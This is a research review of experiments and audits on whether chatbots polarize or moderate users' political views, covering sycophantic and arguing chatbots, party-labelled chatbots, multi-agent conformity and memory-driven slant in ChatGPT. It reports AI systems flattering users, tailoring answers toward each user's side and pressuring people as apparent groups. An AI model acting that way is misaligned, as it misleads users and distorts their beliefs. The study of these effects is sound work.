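Participants who had talked to the listening chatbot were also more willing to talk to a human opponent, by 0.29 SD. They adopted some of its courtesy during the conversation but did not keep it when they later replied to another participant on a different topic. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that people who had first talked to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion did express more agreement in a later discussion with another person. The opposing chatbot in that experiment shifted opinions more than the others, although people trusted it less.

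Argument may not persuade everyone. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes 336 people's conversations with chatbots that argued from political values. In an exploratory reading of the conversations, moderates who were open to other people's arguments seemed the easiest to convince, whereas people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. Hruschka and Appel chose the issue on which each person was most extreme and still found movement toward the middle on average, so entrenchment cannot have been the usual response there, though a minority may have become entrenched.

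### A chatbot that aims for the middle

The opponents in those experiments argued for the other side. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a paper from the German research institute ZEW, tested a chatbot that tried to move people only as far as the midpoint. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much the country should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level, and Walter excluded people who chose it at the start. The rest talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In the treatment group, the chatbot was given the participant's rating and used fact-checked arguments to move them toward 4.

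Compared with the control group, the treatment group moved 0.39 points closer to 4, an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations. Walter describes this as reducing polarization by roughly 20 percentage points. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15 percent in the treatment group, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, and did not change in the control group. Most people in both groups gave the same answer as before, so the whole effect came from a minority of participants.

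About a month later, Walter surveyed the participants again, using a different account name and page design and adding unrelated questions so that they wouldn't connect the two surveys. Seventy percent took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. Those who returned had responded to the first conversation much as the full sample had, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the result. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than the experiments on agreement provide.

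The size of the effect depends on an unusual control group. Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make participants feel validated and to leave them with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance." The 0.39-point effect is therefore the difference between an arguing chatbot and an agreeing one. If agreement made people's views more extreme, the effect of argument alone would be smaller. The unchanged gap in the control group suggests that six minutes of validation did not make views much more extreme, although a natural drift toward the middle could have hidden a small effect.

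Participants' feelings changed less than their positions. The arguing chatbot had no significant effect on how warmly they felt toward people with a very different opinion, or on whether they thought such people shared their moral values. It did increase how well participants said they understood those people. Participants could also contact their representative in Congress, but too few did so for any difference between the groups to be detectable.

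#### A person, a page of text and a chatbot

In August 2025, Walter compared the chatbot with two older methods of persuasion. The 838 participants rated whether the country should admit fewer immigrants each year, and Walter again excluded people at the midpoint. One group then talked to the chatbot, a second talked to a human from the opposite side, who would earn a dollar for changing their opinion, and a third read a list of arguments. The chatbot and the human persuaders had the same list.

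Polarization fell by around 10 percentage points after each method, and no method did significantly better than another. The drop was clear after the text and the chatbot but not statistically significant after the human conversation. There was no untreated group, so some of the drop could be the kind of drift that Hruschka and Appel's control group probably showed. The experiment is therefore better for comparing the three methods than for establishing how well any of them works.

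A page of text did as well as a conversation, which suggests that the information mattered more than the medium. People who reported learning something new moved further toward the middle, especially if they trusted the source. Those who enjoyed themselves more did not move further once Walter took learning and trust into account. The chatbot typically used five arguments per conversation and the humans three, but with the chatbot, each extra argument went with less movement. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the experiment in which facts, not validation, made people more extreme.

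The chatbot did have an advantage in how people saw their opponents afterward. After talking to it, people agreed slightly more (2.9 points out of 100) that their opponents shared their moral values. People who had read the text or talked to a human reported understanding their opponents less than before. Even the human persuaders, who moved a little toward the middle, felt slightly colder toward the other side afterward. These differences did not affect generosity. When participants could share a dollar with someone who held the opposite opinion, they gave 20 to 25 cents on average in all three groups.

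### The same effect in opposite directions

The researchers told the chatbots whether to agree or argue, which can explain why one group's results seem to show that chatbots polarize people and another's that they do the reverse. Rathje and colleagues used both kinds of instruction in the same experiments, and their disagreeable chatbot made people less extreme, as Hruschka and Appel's did. In all of this work, people tended to move toward the case they had heard, becoming more extreme if it was their own side's and less extreme if it was their opponents' or a moderate one.

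The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can shift opinions in either direction. They don't show which direction is more common in ordinary use, because no company ships a chatbot with instructions to dispute every opinion or endorse every one. The more common direction depends on how chatbots behave without an assigned role.

### What an ordinary chatbot does

On personal conflicts, commercial chatbots endorse users' actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment did, so the experiment's effects did not depend on making the chatbot unusually agreeable. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

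On politics, the unprompted chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' work looked more like the control than like the sycophantic chatbots. The first experiment had only about 270 people per group, if the groups were equal, so it could have missed a shift much smaller than the 2.68 points that the sycophantic version produced. Still, there is no sign that the unprompted chatbots had the full effect of the sycophantic ones.

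An experiment from October 2026 found that an ordinary chatbot can both flatter people and bring them closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, investing, forecasting the stock market and deciding how far to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

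The ordinary chatbot made 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and its tone was agreeable and flattering in every task. Nevertheless, users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than people who had decided without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version reduced the convergence but did not leave users significantly further apart than people who had decided without a chatbot.

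To see how biased advice can bring people together, suppose that two people stand at 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and that an impartial adviser would recommend 5 to both. An ordinary chatbot shades its advice by half a point to please each of them, so it recommends 4.5 to one and 5.5 to the other. Each then moves halfway toward what she takes the honest advice to be. A more sycophantic chatbot shades its advice by 1.5 points and recommends 3.5 and 6.5. The gap between the two people, which began at 2, depends on whether they allow for flattery:

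| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users allow for the usual half point of flattery | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Users take the advice at face value | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With these invented numbers, flattery widens the gap only if the advice is more extreme than the user's own position. Mildly flattering advice is still more moderate than her position, so even a user who takes it at face value moves toward the middle. The top row matches the experiment, in which the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap and the more sycophantic one left it about where it would otherwise have been. Conlon and Schwardmann propose a similar explanation, that users have learned roughly how much chatbots flatter them and are misled by extra flattery because they do not expect it. Consistent with this explanation, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less.

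Batista and Griffiths's model has a more pessimistic result because its sycophantic chatbot draws every piece of evidence from the user's own hypothesis. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, about three in eight of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer, so people learned something from it.

These results may not hold for politics. When a participant has just decided that she leans toward giving a stranger nothing, she has no political party that agrees with her and no history of defending the choice. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, which gives some reason to think the results generalize. But the unprompted chatbots that discussed guns and abortion produced no detectable convergence.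 The safest reading is that an ordinary chatbot narrows differences when people are open to advice and leaves firm political positions roughly unchanged.

These experiments also tested only a few of the models that people use. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the study's ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

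### Which chatbot people would choose

These experiments are informative because they assign chatbots at random, but outside them people choose their own. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent, mostly because they felt that it understood them and was easy to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

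A rough calculation shows how much such choices could matter. Suppose people had to pick either the sycophantic or the disagreeable chatbot from the political experiments, and each had the same effect on people who picked it as on people assigned to it. Average extremity would rise if more than 46 percent picked the sycophantic one. If 54.6 percent did, it would rise by about 0.4 points, or by about 1.5 points if everyone else used an ordinary chatbot with no effect instead of the disagreeable one. The preference that Ibrahim and colleagues measured concerned personal advice, so the share could be quite different for politics.

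Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The two results are compatible if people like some agreement but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already flattered its users, so the extra flattery may have been more than they wanted. Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared an agreeable chatbot with ones that withheld agreement or challenged the user. If people do prefer a limited amount of agreement, companies have little reason to make chatbots much more sycophantic or to make them argue.

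The calculation also assumes that people who choose agreement respond to it like everyone else. Someone who seeks support may welcome every supporting fact and move further than a randomly assigned participant, or she may already be so extreme that she has little room to move. People who choose to hear the other side may be those whom argument would moderate least, because they were already near the middle. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that people wanted AI advice mainly in the tasks where it did less to bring them together, but they did not study people who were choosing a chatbot for its politics.

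An arguing chatbot may therefore lose the people it might moderate, since they can stop using it. Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the arguing chatbot less than the one that validated them. Courtesy helps a good deal, as Hruschka and Appel's participants were 1.35 SD more willing to return to the listening chatbot than to the blunt one, even though both had opposed their strongest opinion. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which gave chatbots party labels, some participants did not recognize that a respectful chatbot was disagreeing with them, particularly when it carried their own party's label.

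## Experiments that vary who the chatbot seems to speak for

If users see a chatbot as a company's representative, its opinion about tariffs should not change what they think Republicans or Democrats believe about tariffs. Researchers can test part of this claim by using the same software and varying whom it seems to speak for, or how many speakers there seem to be.

### A chatbot with a party label

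*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* reports a September 2025 experiment in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that spoke for one of the two parties. Participants each chose a political topic that mattered to them and wrote a few sentences about their position. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 condensed these sentences into one statement, which the participant could correct. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 and estimated separately how much Democrats and Republicans would agree with it. The difference between those two estimates measured perceived polarization.

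GPT-4.1 also played the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned it the participant's party or the other party, and separately told it to agree or disagree with the participant. For example, a Democrat who opposed the government's tariffs might talk to a Republican chatbot that also opposed them. It would begin, "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you." The conversation could last up to four exchanges. Among real people, party and position usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one changes a listener's mind, but a chatbot can be given any combination of the two.

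The researchers used as their baseline the group whose chatbot was from their own party and agreed with them, because most political conversation is like this. The table shows how the other three groups differed from the baseline group right after the conversation, in points on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Own party, disagrees | Other party, agrees | Other party, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −3.1 | −5.3 | −3.0 |
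| Warmth toward own party | −2.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Warmth toward the other party | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.3 | +2.3 |
| Perceived polarization on the issue | −4.6 | −9.6 | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Perceived distance between self and own party | +5.4 | +1.0 (not significant) | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Perceived distance between self and the other party | −2.2 | −11.3 | −1.4 (not significant) |
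| Extremity of own position | −1.4 (not significant) | +1.1 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |

A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant had the largest effect. Participants initially placed the other party about 55 points away from themselves on their chosen issue. After a few messages with this chatbot, they placed it 11 points closer, a fifth of the distance. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with her also reduced polarization, but mostly by making her feel colder toward her own party and further from it.

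Participants revised their picture of Republicans or Democrats after talking to the chatbot, but their own positions hardly moved, so these changes were not persuasion. They revised it even though, when the chatbot took an unexpected side, they rated its accuracy in representing the party below the midpoint of the scale on average.

#### Doubts about the comparison

The chatbots that disagreed had an extra instruction to correct people's tendency to overestimate how much they agree with their own party and underestimate how much they agree with the other. Some of these chatbots may therefore have told participants outright that their party was divided. The chatbots that agreed had no such instruction, so it cannot explain the largest effect.

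Many participants also didn't notice when the chatbot disagreed with them. Only 54 percent of those whose own party's chatbot disagreed said afterward that it had mostly done so, compared with 63 percent when the chatbot spoke for the other party. Among participants who correctly identified the chatbot's stance, disagreement from the other party's chatbot no longer had a significant effect on affective polarization. The effect in the full sample may have come from people who mistook courtesy for agreement. When the other party's chatbot agreed, perceived polarization fell by 11.4 points among those who identified its stance correctly, more than in the full sample.

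All the figures are differences between groups that talked to a chatbot. There was no untreated group, so part of each difference could be due to people becoming more polarized when they hear their own side agree.

#### What lasted

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey that seemed unrelated to the first. Only one difference was still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still placed their party 3.9 points further from themselves than the baseline group did. Perceived polarization was still 3.6 points lower among people whom the other party's chatbot had agreed with, but this difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

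The only lasting effect was on participants' estimates of what their own party thinks, the kind of belief that matters most to the social-learning argument. That argument predicts that people will soften a position when they find their party less united behind it, but participants as a whole did not. In exploratory analyses, extremity fell by 2.6 points among Democrats whose own side's chatbot disagreed with them, and by 2.8 points among people of either party who had chosen a topic other than the economy. This hints at conformity, but these people had also heard arguments against their position, which alone could have moved them.

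Republicans reacted less than Democrats. Affective polarization fell by 5.1 points among Democrats after a Democratic chatbot disagreed with them, but it did not fall significantly among Republicans after a Republican chatbot did the same.

### What this implies for an assistant without a label

The chatbot's position affected participants' beliefs about a party because the chatbot was labeled as speaking for that party. Among people who talked to the other party's chatbot, those it agreed with placed that party about 10 points closer to themselves than those it disagreed with. When an ordinary assistant agrees with a Democrat about tariffs, she has no party to attribute the opinion to. If the corporate-representative argument is right, her estimate of what Republicans think will not change.

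The experiment is consistent with this prediction but does not test it, because every chatbot in it had a party label. Some evidence also weighs against a clean separation, since Hruschka and Appel's courteous opponent had no label and still improved people's impression of those who disagreed with them. But an unlabeled argument against tariffs would still give a user no information about how many Republicans oppose them.

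A user can also easily prompt an ordinary assistant to add a party label. If she asks what Republicans think about tariffs, the answer will begin much as the experimental chatbot's did. The company is still the speaker, but it is now describing her fellow citizens, and the answer could make the parties seem closer together or further apart. The experiment was unlikely to make them seem further apart, because the researchers had told every chatbot to stay respectful, and the chatbots with surprising views showed participants that the parties were less uniform than they had supposed. An assistant that described Republicans as more extreme than they are could also change how users see the party, but in a way that raises perceived polarization. A chatbot that spoke for the opposing party and disagreed with participants made little difference to perceived polarization, probably because they already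 expected that party to disagree with them.

A party label can also work as a warning. Users whom DiGiuseppe and Robison had warned about ChatGPT's bias changed their minds less and pushed back more during the conversation. That warning was about the product's motives, whereas the label in the partisan-expectations experiment was about the people the chatbot was supposed to represent.

People were most satisfied with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. If it disagreed, their satisfaction fell by 0.8 points on a 5-point scale. If companies sold chatbots with party labels, customers would probably choose one that shared their party and agreed with them, the combination that left people most polarized in this experiment.

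### One machine or several

A feed also has many speakers, and people find it hard to hold out against a unanimous group. In an experiment by Solomon Asch, participants answered an easy visual question after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer, and they gave that answer too in 37 percent of trials. Attempts to repeat this with machines have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites earlier studies in which Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to a group of robots, but Salomons and colleagues found it with a different setup. Other researchers found that children conformed to robots while adults tended to resist.

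In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song and colleagues had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The researchers told participants that the agents were AI, though each had a name and a cartoon face. All the agents in a conversation took the same side, agreeing with the participant on one topic and disagreeing on the other. A single agent presented the whole list of arguments, while several agents took turns presenting the same list, so any difference between the groups came from the number of apparent speakers.

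| | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who reported pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Participants who said that disagreeing agents had changed their opinion at least somewhat | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Average increase in extremity after agents agreed, on a 6-point scale | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Some people felt pressure to conform even though they knew they were talking to machines. On a separate 7-point measure of whether they felt they had to agree, participants with five agents scored 0.7 to 0.8 points higher than those with one. A host agent had pointed out when the others all agreed, and one participant reported feeling like an outsider "for a split second." Another compared the agents to a high school clique. The percentages are based on small counts, however, with one person feeling pressure from a single agent and six feeling it from a group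 of five.

The evidence that several agents change opinions more than one does is weaker. When the agents disagreed with participants, people who talked to three agents moved half a point toward the agents' side, while people who talked to one moved slightly away from it. When the agents agreed with participants, people who talked to five became more extreme than people who talked to three, but neither group differed significantly from people who talked to one. These results therefore don't show that several agreeing agents polarize people more than one does.

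Participants did not report learning more from a larger group. This was sensible, because a company can run five agents on one model, and their agreement is then no better evidence than a single answer. Participants felt social pressure to fit in with the cartoon agents in the chat, but that pressure did not teach them what their own party thinks about self-driving cars.

#### When the machines really differ

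Agreement among AIs is better evidence if they reach their answers separately. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people in an online experiment advice from panels of one, three or five AIs. Participants made 50 predictions about real cases, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would commit another crime, or whether someone would want a second date. Each adviser was a separate statistical model that was right 70 percent of the time, and a language model put the adviser's reasons into words. Participants answered, read the advice and answered again.

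Panel size had little effect on how often people followed the advice, but unanimity had a large effect. In panels of three, participants whose first answer about income differed from the majority's switched 84 percent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44 percent if one adviser dissented. The corresponding figures were 56 and 28 percent for crime, and 63 and 35 percent for dating. Unanimous panels were right more often, so following them was reasonable up to a point, but people followed them too readily. When their first answer about income was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 60 percent of the time against a divided panel and only 21 percent against a unanimous one.

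Participants reported little pressure from the AI, averaging between 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, whether they had one adviser or five. Giving the advisers a more human manner did not raise the average. Tsuchiya and Baba did find some signs of social pressure, including participants who wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. Overall, though, people seem to have followed a unanimous panel because they thought it was probably right. Social pressure may have been more noticeable in Song and colleagues' study because it asked for opinions on two disputed social issues, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba's questions had correct answers.

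A user who puts the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini creates a panel of her own. If rival chatbots tend to agree, as Matthews argues, she may trust the shared answer more than she should, since the companies trained them on similar text. This would tend to bring users together, because people of both parties would get the same answer. It would polarize them only if the chatbots all sided with whichever user was asking.

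*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes groups in which people and AI agents worked toward a common description. As the share of agents rose, the range of expressions narrowed and the pressure to conform grew. But a large share of agents could steer a group only if the agents started out aligned and used stable wording. People were most willing to adopt the agents' expressions in the groups with the most agents, and were also least satisfied with the outcome in those groups.

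### Machines that look like one's own group

A feed influences people partly because they recognize the posters as people like themselves. Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, tested whether AI agents could influence people in the same way. In their experiment, 29 people discussed a children's charity with five agents who encouraged donations. Some participants met agents designed to be similar to them in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation. The others met agents with randomly chosen identities that differed from their own. Before and after the discussion, participants said how much of their payment they would donate, up to $5.

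| | Agents like the participant | Agents unlike the participant |
|---|---|---|
| How common donating seemed in the group | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| How far the group seemed to approve of donating | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Felt peer pressure | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Average donation before the discussion | $0.23 | $0.16 |
| Average donation after the discussion | $1.04 | $0.38 |

The rise in donations was statistically significant only with the similar agents. In both groups, some participants wrote that they had felt pressure because everyone else was donating, although the others were software agents. A group of such agents can thus convey a norm, and it does so better when they resemble the person they are talking to, much as in the social-learning argument about feeds.

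This was a pilot with fewer than 20 people in each group. No participant talked with just one agent, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from having several agents. Most people also already approve of donating to children. The questions about norms are hard to interpret because one asked about pressure to give "when the agents in my group are donating," so a high score may reflect the chat rather than the participant's beliefs about real people of her age or occupation. The partisan-expectations experiment provides stronger evidence on that point because it asked about Democrats and Republicans in general.

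Both experiments suggest that group identity matters more than the number of speakers. One chatbot with a party label changed people's estimates of what a party thinks, while five agents unconnected to any real group mainly made people feel pressured during the conversation. An ordinary assistant is a single speaker and doesn't represent a group.

### Whether users suspect an agenda

People might discount what a company's chatbot says if they thought it wanted to persuade them. Lu and colleagues found that people see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuasion than human sources, which suggests that they mostly do not suspect this motive. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Schoenegger and colleagues, who found that chatbots often did better than professional human debaters at changing political opinions, even when the debaters had a financial incentive to win. The chatbots relied on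 many facts and a lot of reasoning. A listener who does not suspect a motive has less reason to check so many claims, though the debating results do not show that this is why the chatbots did better.

This reputation for neutrality depends on what the chatbot says. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people called chatbots unbiased when the chatbots agreed with them and biased when the chatbots disagreed. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* reports a similar difference. The researchers asked 83 people, mostly students, whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each person spent about five minutes with a chatbot that supported their arguments, opposed them or gave arguments on both sides. Participants then rated how credible the chatbot's advice was and whether it seemed free of a hidden agenda. On a 7-point scale, the balanced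 chatbot scored 5.5, the supportive one 5.2 and the opposing one 4.6.

Even the opposing chatbot scored above the midpoint, so users did not come to see it as a spokesperson when it disagreed with them. Three users did find it pushy or rigid, and one thought it unreliable because it had switched to her view after she questioned it once. A chatbot told to oppose whatever the user says can do this, since it must change sides when the user does.

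Although participants trusted the opposing chatbot less, 59 percent changed their answer after talking to it, compared with 31 percent after the balanced chatbot and 33 percent after the supportive one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The researchers counted any change between agreeing, disagreeing and having no clear view, in any direction. Many of these changes were probably ordinary wavering, since a third of people changed their answer even after a chatbot had supported everything they said.

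#### Taking the chatbot's manner into a human discussion

The same experiment then tested what happens when people move from a private chatbot to a conversation with another person. Each participant discussed the topic for about ten minutes with someone who secretly worked for the researchers. This partner disagreed at first, using prepared arguments, and slowly worked toward a consensus.

Participants who had used the supportive chatbot agreed with the partner in 49 percent of their replies, compared with 31 percent for those who had used the opposing one. The balanced group, at 39 percent, did not differ significantly from either. Open disagreement was rare in all three groups, at 11 to 14 percent of replies. The analysis treated each reply as a separate case, although one person typically contributed about six, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if each reply came from a different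 person.

If the result holds, flattery from a chatbot in private could make people more pleasant to those who disagree with them, at least for a few minutes, which is the opposite of what critics of sycophancy fear. However, the topic was not partisan, and participants knew that the discussion would end only when they and their partner agreed. People who had faced the opposing chatbot more often praised their human partner's reasoning, while the others talked about friendliness. A private conversation may therefore affect what a user notices about her peers even if it gives her no information about their views.

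### The missing comparison

An older experiment compared a chatbot with a website while keeping the news source and content the same. Zarouali, Makhortykh and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming polarization with chatbot news?*, showed 190 young Dutch adults one of two versions of a short news story from the public broadcaster NOS. Both versions reported that 19 percent of immigrants were unemployed, but one presented the figure in a way favorable to immigration and the other in an unfavorable way. Participants either read the story on a copy of the NOS website or received it from a simple scripted chatbot under the NOS name.

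People who received a story that went against their views found it more credible from the chatbot (6.2 on a 7-point scale) than from the website (5.5). They also described the chatbot as friendlier and more sociable, although they called it less humanlike when asked directly. Zarouali and colleagues conclude that the chatbot also made people agree more with the opposing story, but the averages they print show the reverse, 3.7 for the chatbot and 4.3 for the website. The finding on agreement is therefore unreliable until someone resolves the contradiction. The credibility result suggests that people can find a story more believable from a company's chatbot than from its web page, which is evidence against the idea that users discount the chatbot as the company's mouthpiece.

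Neither version came from the reader's peers. Cheng and colleagues compared replies that people thought a human or an AI had written, but the supposed human was an anonymous stranger commenting on a personal quarrel. None of these experiments took the same slanted case against immigration and compared its effect as a company chatbot's answer with its effect as posts by members of the reader's own party. Such an experiment would need to ask people both what they think about immigration and what they believe their party thinks. If the corporate-representative argument is right, the chatbot's answer and the posts might both change the reader's own opinion, but only the posts should change the reader's estimate of the party's opinion.

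## Audits of what chatbots tell people of different politics

In the experiments so far, researchers told chatbots to agree, argue or adopt a party label. Whether ordinary chatbots polarize their users depends on what they tell a Republican and a Democrat who ask the same thing. Researchers study this with audits, asking a chatbot identical questions under different conditions and comparing the answers. Answers could differ because one chatbot adapts to each user, or because Republicans and Democrats use different chatbots with different political leanings.

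### From typed labels to real accounts

In an early audit, *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (2023), Lazovich gave ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation before asking it factual questions. MIT researchers then studied 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 election (Fortune, 2025). One of the researchers suggested that developers have chatbots start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the user shape the rest through follow-up questions. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) came closer to ordinary use by relying on ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, which retain a user's opinions and preferences.

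Audits can mislead even when they give the model no information about the user. Models given a political questionnaire usually score on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that these scores partly reflect sycophancy toward whoever the model infers is asking. A model that infers it is being questioned by a researcher may give answers that suit a researcher. If so, its answers to an anonymous questionnaire are a poor guide to what it tells a conservative user.

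### ChatGPT in the last days before the midterms

Most auditors also reach models through an API, a connection for programmers that bypasses the finished product and its memory. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy used people's own accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants reported their party, ideology, feelings toward each party and voting intention. The researchers did not give ChatGPT these answers, though it may have inferred some from earlier conversations.

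A browser extension then sent political questions through each participant's account. The questions included where the Senate candidates stood on corruption, how tariffs had affected the country, what was happening in local elections, and whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of each answer from −3 (most pro-Democratic) to +3 (most pro-Republican). Neither was told whether memory was on.

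#### Why each question went out four times

ChatGPT's answer to the same question varies each time, so an answer with memory will differ from one without it even if memory has no effect. The researchers use the second answer in each setting to measure this random variation and subtract it.

Suppose a Republican's two answers without memory score 0 and 0.5, and her two answers with memory score 0.5 and 1.5. The two answers without memory differ by 0.5 even though the settings were the same. If the researchers pair each answer with memory with each answer without it, the four pairs differ by 0.75 on average. Chance accounts for 0.5 of that, which leaves 0.25 for memory. One user's result could still be due to chance, so the researchers average over many users and questions.

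In the actual audit, this leftover difference was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. It shows that memory changed the slant of answers, but not whether the changes had a consistent direction. When memory was on, answers moved toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 SD. Random variation tends to cancel out in this average because it pushes some answers left and others right.

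If Democrats' and Republicans' answers each moved by that average, they would end up 0.20 standard deviations further apart. If the same conversion applies, that is about 0.17 points, or less than 3 percent of the judges' full scale.

The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice. The researchers also found no substantial differences in the sources or tone of the answers. The slant seems to have come from emphasis. For instance, ChatGPT might answer a question about tariffs accurately for two users but begin with shop prices for one and factory jobs for the other.

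#### What the comparison could miss

The researchers call these results preliminary and expect the numbers to change as they refine their methods. The 0.10 SD estimate also comes from one product and a few days of unusually heavy political news.

With memory switched off, ChatGPT can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and records of how she uses the product. If it tailors answers to those, the audit understates the total effect of personalization. Some users also have little stored in memory. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined the complete ChatGPT records of more than 1,200 people and found saved memories for 766 of them, about 16 each. But ChatGPT's memory system now also draws on previous conversations that users never asked it to remember.

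The average also cannot show which facts about a user matter. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an audit designed to test such facts separately. The audit gives an AI agent a single memory about its user, such as that the user is a Democrat, works as a real estate broker or does not trust the mainstream media. Real estate brokerage is among the most Republican occupations in the United States, so that memory tests whether the agent guesses a user's politics from a job. Another memory, that the user keeps a houseplant on her desk, serves as a placebo.

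#### From a slanted answer to a changed mind

A 0.10 SD shift in an answer toward a user's side is measured against the spread of the judges' ratings, which has no fixed relation to the spread of people's opinions. It therefore does not show how far the user's own opinion moves. An answer can change a user's opinion only if she reads it, believes it, and finds something in it she did not already think. A Republican who has heard the case for tariffs many times may learn nothing from an answer that puts it first.

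A user's response also depends on whether she expects flattery. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* mathematically models an AI that has more information than the user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how she will feel. A sophisticated user expects the flattery and filters out the predictable part, but she still learns less than she would from an impartial adviser because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. A user who underestimates the flattery mistakes it for information, and her politics then distort her factual beliefs. The Princeton slant would be hard for anyone to filter out, since it is small and a user never sees the answer that someone else received.

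The audit also doesn't show whether chatbots affect perceived polarization. An answer about where the Senate candidates stand describes the parties, so a change of emphasis could make an opponent sound more extreme. The judges rated which side each answer favored, not how extreme it made the opponent sound.

### Users who say where they stand

The Princeton questions did not include the user's opinion. Chatbots' answers can diverge much further when users give their own opinion before asking for the chatbot's. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six models from different companies. Scripted users revealed their position over seven messages of small talk. On abortion, these positions ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The users then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.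 Two AI judges scored every answer that took a position on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and counted a survey of both sides without a verdict as a refusal.

| Model | Answers that took no position | Average position, lowest to highest group of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
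| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate when it answered |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. The ranges for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are less certain than GPT-5.5's because they come from the minority of answers that took a side.

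Timoneda points out that an average over all users would hide most of this. A model that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer, and one that is pro-choice with liberals and pro-life with conservatives could all average 5, though only the last would give the two groups different answers. A company could therefore publish a neutral average for a chatbot that helps polarize its users.

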